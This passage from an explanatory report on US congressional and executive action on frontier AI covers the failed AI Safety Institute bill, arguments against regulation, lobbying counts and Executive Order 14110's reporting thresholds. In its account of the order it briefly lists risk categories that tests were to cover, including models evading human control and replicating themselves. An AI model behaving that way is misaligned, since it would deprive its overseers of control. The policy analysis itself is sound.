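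The ban applied to the whole federal government, not just the institute. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a data scientist at Brown University, wrote that it would destroy Cantwell's bill and gut the executive order, according to IT Brew. A committee spokesperson said Cantwell had accepted the amendment to avoid delay, "knowing there will be many opportunities to fix the legislation".

Section 305 would have barred temporary fellows, the outside experts and contractors who work in agencies for a limited time, from doing work that only government officials should do. It would also have required agencies to audit them every year. This matched Cruz's complaint about company employees writing the government's rules. The Future of Life Institute feared it would also keep away specialists the test program needed. An amendment from Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, would have barred China from the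 bill's proposed standards alliances until it met its trade commitments. Another, from Young, would have created a foundation to raise private money for NIST.

### Other bills approved that day

The committee approved several related bills by voice vote. The VET AI Act, sponsored by John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, would have required NIST to write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators who check companies' claims about their models. The TEST AI Act would have directed NIST and the Energy Department to build facilities for testing AI systems, much as S. 4178 would have.

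The AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act went further. Its Republican sponsor, John Thune, described its requirements in *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (Office of Senator John Thune, 2024). Large internet platforms would have had to tell users when they were seeing AI-generated content. Companies using AI for the most critical purposes would have had to assess the risks and certify that they met Commerce Department standards. *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), a summary by the law firm Mintz, overlooked these duties when it said that only the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images, would change substantive law.

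These duties depended on how a company used AI, so training a frontier model would not have triggered them. Thune, who became majority leader the following January, asked Schumer to bring the bill to the floor. Republican views evidently varied more than Cruz's speech suggested, since a party leader was sponsoring mandatory rules on the day Cruz attacked voluntary ones.

### The House version

The House counterpart, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, the two Californians who led the House AI task force. The House Science Committee approved it on 11 September, at a session that advanced nine bipartisan AI bills (DLA Piper, 2024). The table compares the House bill with the Senate text, based partly on a comparison by the Future of Life Institute.

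| | S. 4178, as amended | H.R. 9497 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the body | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Mission | Help develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Advance the measurement of AI reliability, security and safety; develop voluntary practices and standards |
| Test facilities | Joint program with the Energy Department | None |
| Money | None for the institute | $10 million for fiscal 2025 |
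| Specially hired experts | Up to 30, until the end of 2035 | Up to 15, until 2029 |
| Expiry | Test program ends after seven years | Whole program ends after six years |
| Companies' information | Confidential material stays with the company and the institute | No government, federal or state, may use it to regulate the company that gave it |

The $10 million was an authorization, so Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate spending act. That is presumably why NOTUS reported that neither bill had dedicated funding.

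The Future of Life Institute preferred the House bill's broader mission but called its bar on regulatory use "highly risky", because regulators could not have acted on a company's own data even if it revealed an urgent danger. The objection is sound, but the Senate's confidentiality clause would have had a similar effect on anything a company chose to mark confidential. The two bills were quite similar, and Young later said he would be "happy to call it something else", which would have resolved the difference in name.

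Several groups had no preference between the two bills. TechNet, which represents technology executives, endorsed both. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute* credits the October letter to more than 60 organizations. The letter asked the leaders of both chambers to agree on final legislation before the end of the year, but no agreed text became public.

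### After the election

Supporters had counted on passing a bill in the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. Tony Samp, who led AI policy at DLA Piper, told Axios after the July markup that this period had "always been the window for eventual compromise". Then Republicans won the presidency and both chambers. Axios counted 24 legislative days left in the year and saw little reason for Republicans to bargain when they could wait for full control. Democrats mainly wanted to confirm Biden's judges. Only the annual defense bill looked likely to include any AI legislation.

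Some Republicans kept trying to pass the legislation. Mike Rounds, Young's fellow Republican in the AI Working Group, cosponsored S. 4178 after the election. He argued that agencies could not each hire their own AI experts and needed one place to share them. Obernolte told NOTUS he was "highly confident" that at least part of the legislation would advance, and Lieu said it had "a reasonable shot".

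The negotiators released the final defense bill on 7 December. It did not authorize the institute or the research resource, though it contained the military AI provisions already described. Schumer and Speaker Mike Johnson had been working on a package of AI measures to attach to must-pass legislation, but Axios reported that it "didn't materialize". The following week Schumer told the Senate that he and Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, and that Senate Republicans had walked away after the election. He did not blame Johnson, and said the two were still talking.

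Schumer had an obvious interest in this version, and outsiders cannot tell how firm the agreement was because nobody published the package. The reporting on S. 4178 is more specific. According to Axios, Cruz was one of "a few" Republican holdouts and objected to several AI measures that lawmakers had hoped to attach to must-pass bills. The report does not name the others. A few senators can block an addition to a defense bill because negotiators usually want the senior members of both parties on the relevant committee to approve it, and Cruz was the senior Republican on Commerce.

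The remaining option was the December government spending bill. Its first version, released on 17 December, included the TAKE IT DOWN Act and limits on American investment in Chinese technology, Axios reported. It omitted the other AI bills whose sponsors had tried to get them included. The next day, Cantwell's committee formally reported S. 4178 to the Senate, nearly five months after voting for it. This made the bill eligible for ordinary floor action about two weeks before the Congress ended.

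Trump and Elon Musk attacked the spending bill that same day, and Republican leaders abandoned it. The much shorter act that Biden signed on 21 December left out both the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the investment limits. S. 4178, which had never been in the spending bill, lapsed with the 118th Congress.

### A few holdouts, or a dispute about the institute

Young said of the bill's failure that nobody had ever raised "a substantive objection" to the policy. On this view, a handful of senators delayed the bill until there was no time left to pass it, even though most of their colleagues would have voted for it.

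The vote count partly supports him. The whole Democratic side and the bill's four Republican sponsors would have been five votes short of cloture. Thune's bill and the five or more Republicans who voted for the CREATE AI Act suggest that the bill could have won those votes. Cruz could refuse unanimous consent and discourage negotiators, but he could not have defeated the bill alone if Schumer had been willing to spend several days on it, which Schumer never tried.

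But Young was wrong that nobody had objected on substance. Cruz told the committee that the bill would write into law "a radical AI Safety Institute run by White House political officials", according to MeriTalk. He pointed to NIST's guidance on generative AI, which listed misinformation, environmental harm and "societal and systemic biases" among the risks. Cantwell saw the institute as a laboratory for measuring how well AI systems work, but Cruz thought Democrats could use its technical standards to bring their views on race and speech into the industry.

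His concern went beyond the text of the bill, which gave the institute no enforcement power. But voluntary standards can become compulsory when an agency or a later law refers to them, so a senator who opposed federal AI rules had some reason to worry about who wrote the standards. The committee had an example before it in Thune's bill, under which NIST would have recommended safeguards for important uses of AI and the White House budget office would then have overseen their adoption across agencies.

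It is harder to say whether any change to the text would have satisfied Cruz. Section 304 already barred the work on bias that he most disliked, but he was still objecting in December. He may have opposed the institute in any form, but he also had little reason to believe his section would survive, because Cantwell's staff had said publicly that Democrats would have chances to "fix" the bill later.

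The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz cosponsored, was approved by the same committee on the same day and also failed in December. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that he steered it through Congress the following spring. The comparison is imperfect because intimate images were an easier cause than AI standards, but it shows that a bill that had failed only for lack of time could pass within five months when Cruz, the new Commerce chair, wanted it.

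Young said in December 2024 that he would reintroduce S. 4178 the next year, but he and Cantwell did not do so until 26 February 2026, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). By then the Trump administration had kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its survival suggests that Republicans objected less to a federal body that tests AI than to the one Biden had built. Hickenlooper and Blackburn joined the new bill, which would authorize the center under its new name and keep its standards voluntary (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*).

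## The case against new rules for frontier AI

Cruz's objections to the AI Safety Institute came from a broader case against federal AI rules that he had made in September 2023. Others made parts of the same case for different reasons. House Republican leaders also wanted to leave the industry mostly alone. Venture investors and developers of open models feared rules that would favor OpenAI and Google and put everyone else at a disadvantage. Some civil rights advocates wanted strict regulation, but thought that talk of runaway AI distracted from the harm automated systems were already doing to people.

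### Writing rules before anyone understands the harm

That spring's open letter had asked AI laboratories to pause. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives*, a statement for a Senate hearing, Cruz turned the idea around: "let's pause before we regulate." He relied on three main premises:

- Congress knows so little about AI that its rules would do more harm than good.
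- Rules aimed at imaginary dangers still cost money, and start-ups can least afford them.
- Earlier panics, over cars, typewriters and recorded sound, faded as people adapted.

Cruz concluded that Congress should first review the laws it already had. By 2024 he was also calling for "incremental and targeted" bills such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank whose views he attached to his statement, added that developers update some systems weekly or daily, so an audit required by law could be out of date before it was finished. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told the eighth Insight Forum in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that people who predict the end of humanity often offer little or no data.

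Cruz's main evidence was the history of the internet. In *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet*, his statement for a July 2024 Senate Commerce Committee hearing, he said that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that America's was now nearly 50 percent larger. He gave much of the credit to Congress and the Clinton administration for leaving the early internet alone. But the two economies also differ in population growth, energy costs and access to capital, so the gap alone is weak evidence about the effects of internet law.

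Supporters of regulation drew the opposite lesson from the internet's history. Hendrix records that the May 2023 hearing opened with a statement, read in a cloned voice, that blamed the misuse of personal data and the spread of disinformation on technology that had outpaced regulation. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, later argued that lawmakers had also waited to regulate social media, and that users were still being harmed as a result. Both accounts can be true, since internet companies grew quickly and some of their products did harm.

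We can learn little from either account about a rare catastrophe, which nobody can correct afterwards. The libertarian Cato Institute, in another excerpt that Cruz attached, allowed for regulation of specific harms that were certain or highly likely to be catastrophic or irreversible. By that standard, whether to regulate frontier AI depends on how likely such harms are, and the experts at the eighth forum could not agree on the likelihood even roughly.

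The argument that Congress knows too little to regulate frontier AI is strongest against a detailed licensing code, which would write today's guesses into law. It is much weaker against a duty to report test results, because a Congress that knows too little has a reason to want them. Yet opponents often resisted reporting too. In March 2024, Republicans on a House subcommittee attacked the reporting duties in Biden's executive order as bad for innovation and said parts of the order had no basis in statute, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2024). Their complaint about legal authority was a reason for Congress to write its own reporting law, but they did not propose one at the hearing.

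### Laws already in force

Cruz argued that Congress should enforce the laws it had, and he named the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Fair Credit Reporting Act. He reasoned from cases like lending, where a bank that turns down borrowers because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a computer makes the decision. French Hill, an Arkansas Republican on the House AI task force, wanted to go "sector by sector" and see what regulators could already do before deciding what was missing.

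In November 2024, RAND researchers similarly noted that tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, would apply to harm from AI without any action by Congress. Steidler's *The Many AI Guardrails We Already Have and the Best Way Forward* quotes them to show how much law already exists, though Steidler still thinks sensible new laws could be worthwhile.

The argument is persuasive for hiring, lending and fraud, but it does not cover much of the frontier problem. Neither of the laws Cruz named would have made Larkspur test its model for help with pathogens or disclose the results. Someone who fell ill in an epidemic might be able to sue, if investigators could trace the pathogen to the model and the company could pay. The threat of a lawsuit gives Larkspur some reason to be careful, but the damage could easily exceed what a company with 200 employees is worth.

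Cruz also read the existing laws narrowly. When the Federal Trade Commission investigated OpenAI, he called the investigation "a clear abuse of authority" and said that policing AI in this way would require a new statute. A senator can consistently want agencies to enforce old laws only as written, but this weakens the argument against new legislation, because laws read more narrowly cover less of AI.

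### Incumbents, open models and "regulatory capture"

Some critics argued that regulation would hand the AI industry to a few companies. Days after the May 2023 hearing, the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity described a license as Sam Altman's "regulatory moat" in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*. In October, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of spreading fear to capture their regulators, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). He thought the real catastrophe would be a handful of companies controlling AI.

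LeCun's remedy was openness, and a month earlier he had argued before the Senate Intelligence Committee for the free exchange of code and trained models (NYU, *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*). Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist and entrepreneur, argued in *Keep Open Source Free* (2023) that legislators should regulate what people do with AI and not the underlying technology. Under this approach, a hospital's diagnostic tool would be subject to medical rules, but the general model it is built on would be unregulated.

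Andreessen Horowitz argued hardest against new rules. After Biden issued his order, the firm sent him a letter of concern, which the heads of the start-ups Replit and Mistral also signed. Casado told the Press Herald that OpenAI and Anthropic did not speak for most people in the industry, whom he called a "silent majority" of builders. After the Senate roadmap came out, the firm's chief legal officer, Ramaswamy, wrote that large companies had used the Insight Forums to promote licensing and shut out competitors.

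All of these people had interests in the debate. Meta released its models' weights, and Andreessen Horowitz invested in start-ups that built on open models. Those interests don't make them wrong, just as OpenAI's interest didn't make Altman wrong. The facts only partly support the theory of regulatory capture. Meta, one of the largest technology companies in the world, was on LeCun's side, and IBM opposed licensing. If incumbents used the forums to push for licensing, they failed, because the roadmap didn't recommend it.

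A high compute threshold, such as the Romney group proposed, would have spared most small developers. Deliberate misuse is the harder problem for Ng's rule, because a person who downloads a model to make a weapon will not obey rules about applications the way a hospital will. Open-model advocates could fairly answer that in 2023 nobody had shown that such a model gave much more help than a search engine, but if a later model did, regulating applications would come too late.

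### Advocates who wanted different rules

LeCun also said that fears of superintelligence distracted people from present problems such as worker exploitation and data theft. Civil rights and consumer groups had made the same point for some time, but they drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Gill, who ran the advocacy group Accountable Tech, asked supporters to back the civil rights experts who would face Marc Andreessen at the second Insight Forum. In her appeal, she called for oversight and cited an essay in *The Atlantic* titled "AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future".

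In *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024), Laura MacCleery of the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS wrote that the real "x-risk" (existential risk) was weak data privacy, given what manipulation and facial recognition could do to a democracy. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wanted Congress to pass the AI Civil Rights Act, which addresses discrimination by automated systems.

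The Blumenthal–Hawley framework tried to deal with both kinds of harm in a single law, but combining them made political opposition more likely. Cruz said that officials' talk of stopping "bias" or "misinformation" in AI was "code for 'speech police'", so strong civil rights provisions would have made his opposition to a bill more certain. A bill about weapons alone, like Romney's, gave civil rights groups little reason to put effort into it. Their priorities made it harder to build a coalition behind one bill, though the groups did not block frontier legislation.

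### China, and the cost of delay

The argument about China united Republicans who disagreed about much else. Its premises are that American developers are slightly ahead, that new rules would slow them, and that Chinese developers would use the time to catch up. If a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks the rules would prevent, the rules are a mistake. Jacob Helberg, an adviser to Palantir and a Trump supporter, told Axios that having to ask the government's permission would "inevitably" slow development.

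In a November 2024 letter to the Attorney General, Cruz also objected that the administration was coordinating its AI policy with Britain and the European Union without direction from Congress (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He claimed that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group that had spoken at an Insight Forum, should have registered as a foreign agent. He argued that European ideas about AI safety would put America behind China and bring in European censorship.

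The letter contrasted American regulation with China's efforts to build its own AI ecosystem. But China regulated its companies too, with binding rules for public generative AI services in force since August 2023. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the case for open models. In his July 2024 markup remarks, as published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz himself had mentioned reports that China was using open-source AI to catch up. If those reports are right, publishing a model's weights may help China more than a reporting rule would.

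Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy replied that safety measures support technological leadership, presumably because customers are slow to adopt systems they don't trust. A later essay in Lawfare gave more concrete examples of government measures that could help America compete, such as the CHIPS Act and a proposal to put location tracking in advanced chips. These examples show that "regulation" is too broad a category for the argument. A reporting duty might occupy a few staff members for some weeks, but the Romney bill allowed a review of up to 90 days, which could matter in a close race. Opponents rarely estimated how much time any particular rule would take, and without such estimates the China argument gives no basis for distinguishing one rule from another.

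### What House Republican leaders ruled out

These arguments mattered most in the House, where Republican leaders decided which bills reached the floor. Speaker Mike Johnson told a forum of technology executives and officials on 1 May 2024 that overregulation would stifle innovation and competition, according to Axios' *Speaker Johnson on AI* (2024). Two weeks later the Senate working group published its roadmap.

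In June, Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana met Republican committee chairs and the Republican members of the House task force. A person in the room described the outcome to Axios' *AI regulation hits a wall in the House* (2024). House Republicans would not support bills that did any of the following:

- set up new agencies
- require licenses
- spend money on research and development
- encourage lawsuits against developers
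- favor one technology over another
- burden new developers

This list excluded nearly everything the Senate was discussing, including the agency, licenses and lawsuits in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the research money that was the roadmap's main request. Scalise confirmed the general position in public, telling Fox News that there was "no consensus right now" and that new regulations would "solve a problem that doesn't exist". He did accept that Congress could look at gaps in existing law.

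Some members thought the two chambers were closer than this sounded. Todd Young said he and Scalise were "actually in agreement" in opposing a new agency and heavy licensing. He said every AI bill with a chance in the Senate that year fit those views. Obernolte, who led the task force, had a short list of "easy, basic bills" to discuss with Scalise. Lieu, his Democratic counterpart, said he was surprised by how little Scalise knew about the task force's work. But Hawley still wanted Congress to act and avoid repeating its mistakes with social media.

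By September, Johnson had lowered expectations further. He told Axios (*Johnson's hands-off plans for AI*, 2024) that the task force's report would avoid "some massive regulatory scheme" and probably would not recommend specific bills. He also saw no need to spend billions on AI. But he was interested in restricting American investment abroad to compete with China.

### The House task force report

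Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had set up the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI in February 2024, with twelve members from each party. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) describes the task force's mandate as setting out the regulatory standards and congressional actions needed to protect consumers and encourage investment. Obernolte had said at the start that the group would write and introduce legislation. He and Lieu did sponsor the House counterpart of the AI Safety Institute bill, but the task force's main product was a report of more than 250 pages, which it released on 17 December 2024.

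The report has 66 key findings and, by its own count, 89 recommendations in fifteen chapters, though Kudrin and colleagues count 85. The task force preferred to let existing regulators handle AI in their own fields, such as finance and health care, and to have Congress fill gaps one at a time. It recommended a study of conflicts between federal and state law. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, welcomed this "sectoral, incremental approach".

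None of the fifteen chapters in the task force's report is mainly about frontier models or catastrophic risk. The task force supported better ways of evaluating AI in the chapter on research and standards, and discussed military uses and China at length in the chapter on national security. In the chapter on open and closed systems, it acknowledged that malicious people could misuse published weights. It did not find that this justified restrictions, but it left open the possibility of imposing them later.

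Readers disagreed about what this meant for the larger dangers. Chilson thought the task force had rejected "AI doom" scenarios. Green-Lowe was pleased that it called some risks "truly new for AI". Fazlullah objected that the report relied on acting after harm occurs and called for no basic safeguards early in a model's development. She identified the main gap. Regulating by sector works well when harm happens inside a sector, but before release, no regulator is obviously responsible for a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

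The task force's 24 members, from both parties, spent most of a year on AI with plenty of expert advice, and did not recommend anything like the bill that the Romney group introduced two days after their report came out. That omission is better evidence of a considered preference than any speech, although a report that needed agreement from both parties was likely to leave out the most disputed remedies. Obernolte did not regard the report as a case for doing nothing. "We have been very vocal in the belief that something needs to be done," he told NOTUS for *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*.

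### Who lobbied, and what it changed

The number of companies and other groups lobbying on AI grew rapidly while Congress debated these proposals. Most of the published figures come from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics. *AI Lobby Expands* explains that OpenSecrets searches lobbying organizations' quarterly disclosure forms for "AI" and "artificial intelligence". *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024) gives the count for 2022, and *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (Tech Edition, 2025) gives the count for 2024.

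| Period | Organizations lobbying on AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 158 | Henshall |
| 2023 | 451 to 460, depending on the report | Henshall; Tech Edition; *AI Lobby Expands* |
| First half of 2024 | More than 550 | *AI Lobby Expands* |
| 2024 | 648 | Tech Edition |

The number of organizations lobbying on AI nearly tripled in 2023 and grew by about 41 percent in 2024, to 648. Tech Edition reports the 2024 increase as 141 percent, but that is the 2024 total as a percentage of the 2023 total. The count includes an organization whether it sent one lobbyist about AI in farming or sixty about frontier models.

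Business had far more lobbyists than its critics did. Public Citizen's *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (2024) found that corporations and allied trade groups had hired 85 percent of the people who lobbied on AI in 2023. The Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 81, followed by the software company Intuit with 64 and Microsoft with 60. Technology companies spent $85.6 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $68 million, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). That total also covers children's safety, patents and broadband, and nobody outside the companies knows how much went to AI.

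The mix of business voices also changed. In the spring of 2023, the executives senators heard from most on frontier AI were those, like Altman, who wanted rules. By early 2024, start-ups and investors were making their own case in Washington, and the AI company Cohere had hired its first head of government relations. Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's partner, called parts of Biden's order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" in an interview for Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). In August 2024, Johnson interviewed Andreessen, and in September Johnson cited his conversations with Silicon Valley when he warned against federal overreach.

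The lack of movement on AI bills is weak evidence that lobbying worked. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that lawmakers and lobbyists pointed to it when they called the campaign a success. But lobbyists have a reason to claim credit for an outcome their clients like, and most bills fail whether or not anyone lobbies against them. Lobbying also increases in response to political activity. The number of lobbyists contacting the White House about AI rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth. Biden signed his order that quarter despite the lobbying.

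The counts also do not show which side an organization took. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all supported the AI Safety Institute bill, and it failed. Henshall reports that companies which welcomed regulation in public were often less accommodating in private meetings, so a company's public position may not match what it lobbied for. To show that lobbying stopped a bill, researchers would need evidence that particular members changed their positions after contact with lobbyists, or at least a comparison with similar bills that attracted less attention. Andreessen may well have strengthened Speaker Johnson's views, for example, but Johnson had already warned against overregulation three months before their public interview.

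### How far inaction was a choice

House Republican leaders deliberately chose not to act on licensing and new agencies. They said in advance what they would refuse, gave reasons, and had the power to keep such bills off the floor. Cruz made a similar choice in the Senate, where he had less power but could still delay a bill.

Neither chamber voted on a licensing or testing bill, so Congress as a whole did not decide against regulating frontier AI. Many members wanted some regulation short of licensing. Opponents had a serious case against giving a new agency power over a technology it could not yet measure. Their case against requiring the few largest developers to test their models and report the results was much weaker, and they seldom argued against that requirement separately.

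## Executive Order 14110: what it required and what only a statute could have done

For about a year, the federal government required the largest AI developers to report on their most powerful models and the safety tests they had run. President Biden imposed this requirement in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, relying on a 1950 statute because Congress had not passed a law requiring such reports.

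Most of the order is addressed to federal agencies. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute testified in March 2024 that it required officials to produce 136 reports, plans and other products, and that it was the third-longest executive order in American history (House Oversight Committee, *White House Overreach on AI*, hearing transcript, 2024). Section 4.2 is the part that applied to frontier developers.

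### How section 4.2 reached private companies

Section 4.2 cites the Defense Production Act as its authority over companies. Congress passed the act during the Korean War so that the president could make sure industry supplied what the military needed. The order does not name a provision of the act, but *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 legal memo from the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that this authority rested mainly on section 705, a power to gather information.

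Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, codified as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information from anyone "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to the extent needed to administer the act. Since 2003 it has expressly covered studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Before starting an inquiry, officials must define its scope and purpose and confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. Anyone who willfully fails to comply can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

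Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start using this power. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a company had to report if it was developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or had shown that it intended to. The reports covered:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
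- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer

NIST was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had already run of whether a model could help terrorists and other non-state groups get biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use tools to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

Section 4.2 did not expressly require companies to run any tests. It also did not require them to hand over model weights, which the bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would require on request. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, told NPR that "the companies can't grade their own homework here" (Michigan Public, 2023). Section 4.2 still let companies evaluate their own models, but they had to report the results to the government.

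On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as covered. Six months later, it had published almost nothing about what it was asking, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have required companies to notify the department every quarter of any covered activity planned for the next six months, and then to answer its questions within 30 days.

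The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that their reports would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about two months' work for one employee at each. Agencies have a reason to keep such estimates low, but even several times as many hours would be a small burden for a company training a frontier model.

### Which models and computers counted

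The order defines a dual-use foundation model mainly by what it can do. The model must be general-purpose, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be very good, or easily modified to be very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards meant to keep users from using these abilities.

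Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the order needed numerical thresholds to decide who had to report. It let the Commerce Department set the technical conditions for reporting and supplied interim ones, measured in arithmetic operations.

| What triggered a report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A model in general | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training |
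| A computing cluster | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data center, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialized model of DNA or proteins could be dangerous at a much smaller size. Such a model might not meet the general definition, which requires usefulness in a wide range of contexts, but the interim condition covered "any model" above that threshold. Commerce's September proposal left these models to a separate survey.

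Anyone who acquired or owned a large enough cluster had to report its location and computing power, even if they were not training a model. The September proposal raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second but no longer required the machines to be in one data center. A company could not have avoided reporting by dividing its chips among several linked buildings.

### Did Larkspur have to report?

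Suppose Larkspur, the invented company from the licensing example, trains its GPT-4-class model in early 2024 on 10,000 chips. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the best available at the time. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so Larkspur gets 40 percent of that speed. The run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

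This is less than a third of the threshold, so Larkspur does not have to report the model. Larkspur's cluster has a capacity of 10¹⁹ operations per second, a tenth of the level that would require a report. The finding that the model gives a novice some help with a pathogen does not trigger a report either, because the interim conditions depended on computing power, not on test results.

For its next model, Larkspur plans to use 40,000 of the same chips for 90 days. That comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so Larkspur has to report the plan before training starts. The cluster itself would not need a report unless it had 100,000 such chips. If Larkspur had instead used its original 10,000 chips to train a model on protein sequences, it would have passed the biological threshold in just under seven hours.

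In September 2024 Commerce said the general threshold was still above "all or virtually all models in use". The order therefore covered mostly the next generation of models, which Altman had also wanted licensing to cover. As a result, the government had no right to see test results for the models people were using.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Section 4.2 relied on a separate law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to cover foreigners who rented American computing power. That law lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. Biden used the emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity, rather than declaring one about AI. He told Congress in *House Document 118-75* that this activity remained an "unusual and extraordinary threat".

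The order directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. In the interim, a model counted if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and was trained on a cluster above the size threshold. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to pass on the same information and verify their customers' identities, or the American provider would have to cut them off.

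Unlike the survey of developers, the cloud duties had no legal force during Biden's term, because Commerce proposed the regulations for them in January 2024 but had not made them final when he left office.

### An institute without a statute

The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developing and testing AI safely. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute to do this kind of work, announcing it two days after Biden signed the order. News reports, including those by MeriTalk and NOTUS, loosely credit the order itself with creating the institute. The distinction mattered later because a president could revoke the order without closing the institute.

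The institute could not demand access to a model. Several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute examine major new models before and after release, but no law required them to continue.

The compulsory reports went to a different part of Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls. The bureau could require a company to answer questions about a model but could not require it to let the government test the model. The AI Safety Institute had staff to do the testing but needed the company's consent. A statute could have given one body both powers, and the Romney group's bill would have partly done so.

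The order also gave the institute no money, as NOTUS noted, so its budget depended each year on appropriators who had never voted on whether to create it.

### What the order could not do

Biden's allies acknowledged on the day he signed the order that it was not enough. "All executive orders are limited in what they can do," Schumer said in the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On President Biden’s Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*. He said it was now up to Congress to "augment, expand, and cement" the order. White House officials said Congress would have to supply the missing enforcement power, according to Michigan Public. Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work* (2023) reported that Biden pressed lawmakers to pass bills on privacy and on protecting children. Such bills would not have given Commerce any more authority over a frontier model.

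The largest gap was that Commerce could not stop a release. If Larkspur's bigger model did alarmingly well on a bioweapons test, the company had to report the result but could then put the model on sale. The Institute for Law & AI asked whether any combination of existing laws could support a full licensing system for frontier models, and its short answer was "no".

The memo identified some partial substitutes. The Defense Production Act also lets a president allocate scarce materials, so in theory the government could have reserved advanced chips for developers that met its safety conditions. But presidents had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and the memo described such an aggressive use as unlikely. Export controls would not have helped with open models, because they generally do not cover software that anyone can freely download.

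The order could not make developers liable for harm either. Section 13 states that the order creates no legal right that anyone can enforce against the government "or any other person". The private lawsuits that Hawley wanted needed an act of Congress, as did large fines. The maximum fine under section 705 of the Defense Production Act is $10,000, compared with up to $1 million a day in the Romney group's bill. Section 705 also allows imprisonment, which probably worried executives more than the fine.

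Section 13 also made all of the order's work "subject to the availability of appropriations", so an agency without funds for a task had to divert money from other work.

Finally, Biden could not bind his successors, and the law he used to require the reports, the Defense Production Act, expires unless Congress keeps extending it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A stopgap funding measure that became law in September moved the next expiry to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The measure passed by votes of 90–6 and 370–48 (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). Even a president who wanted to keep the reports would therefore soon have needed Congress to extend the Act.

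### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

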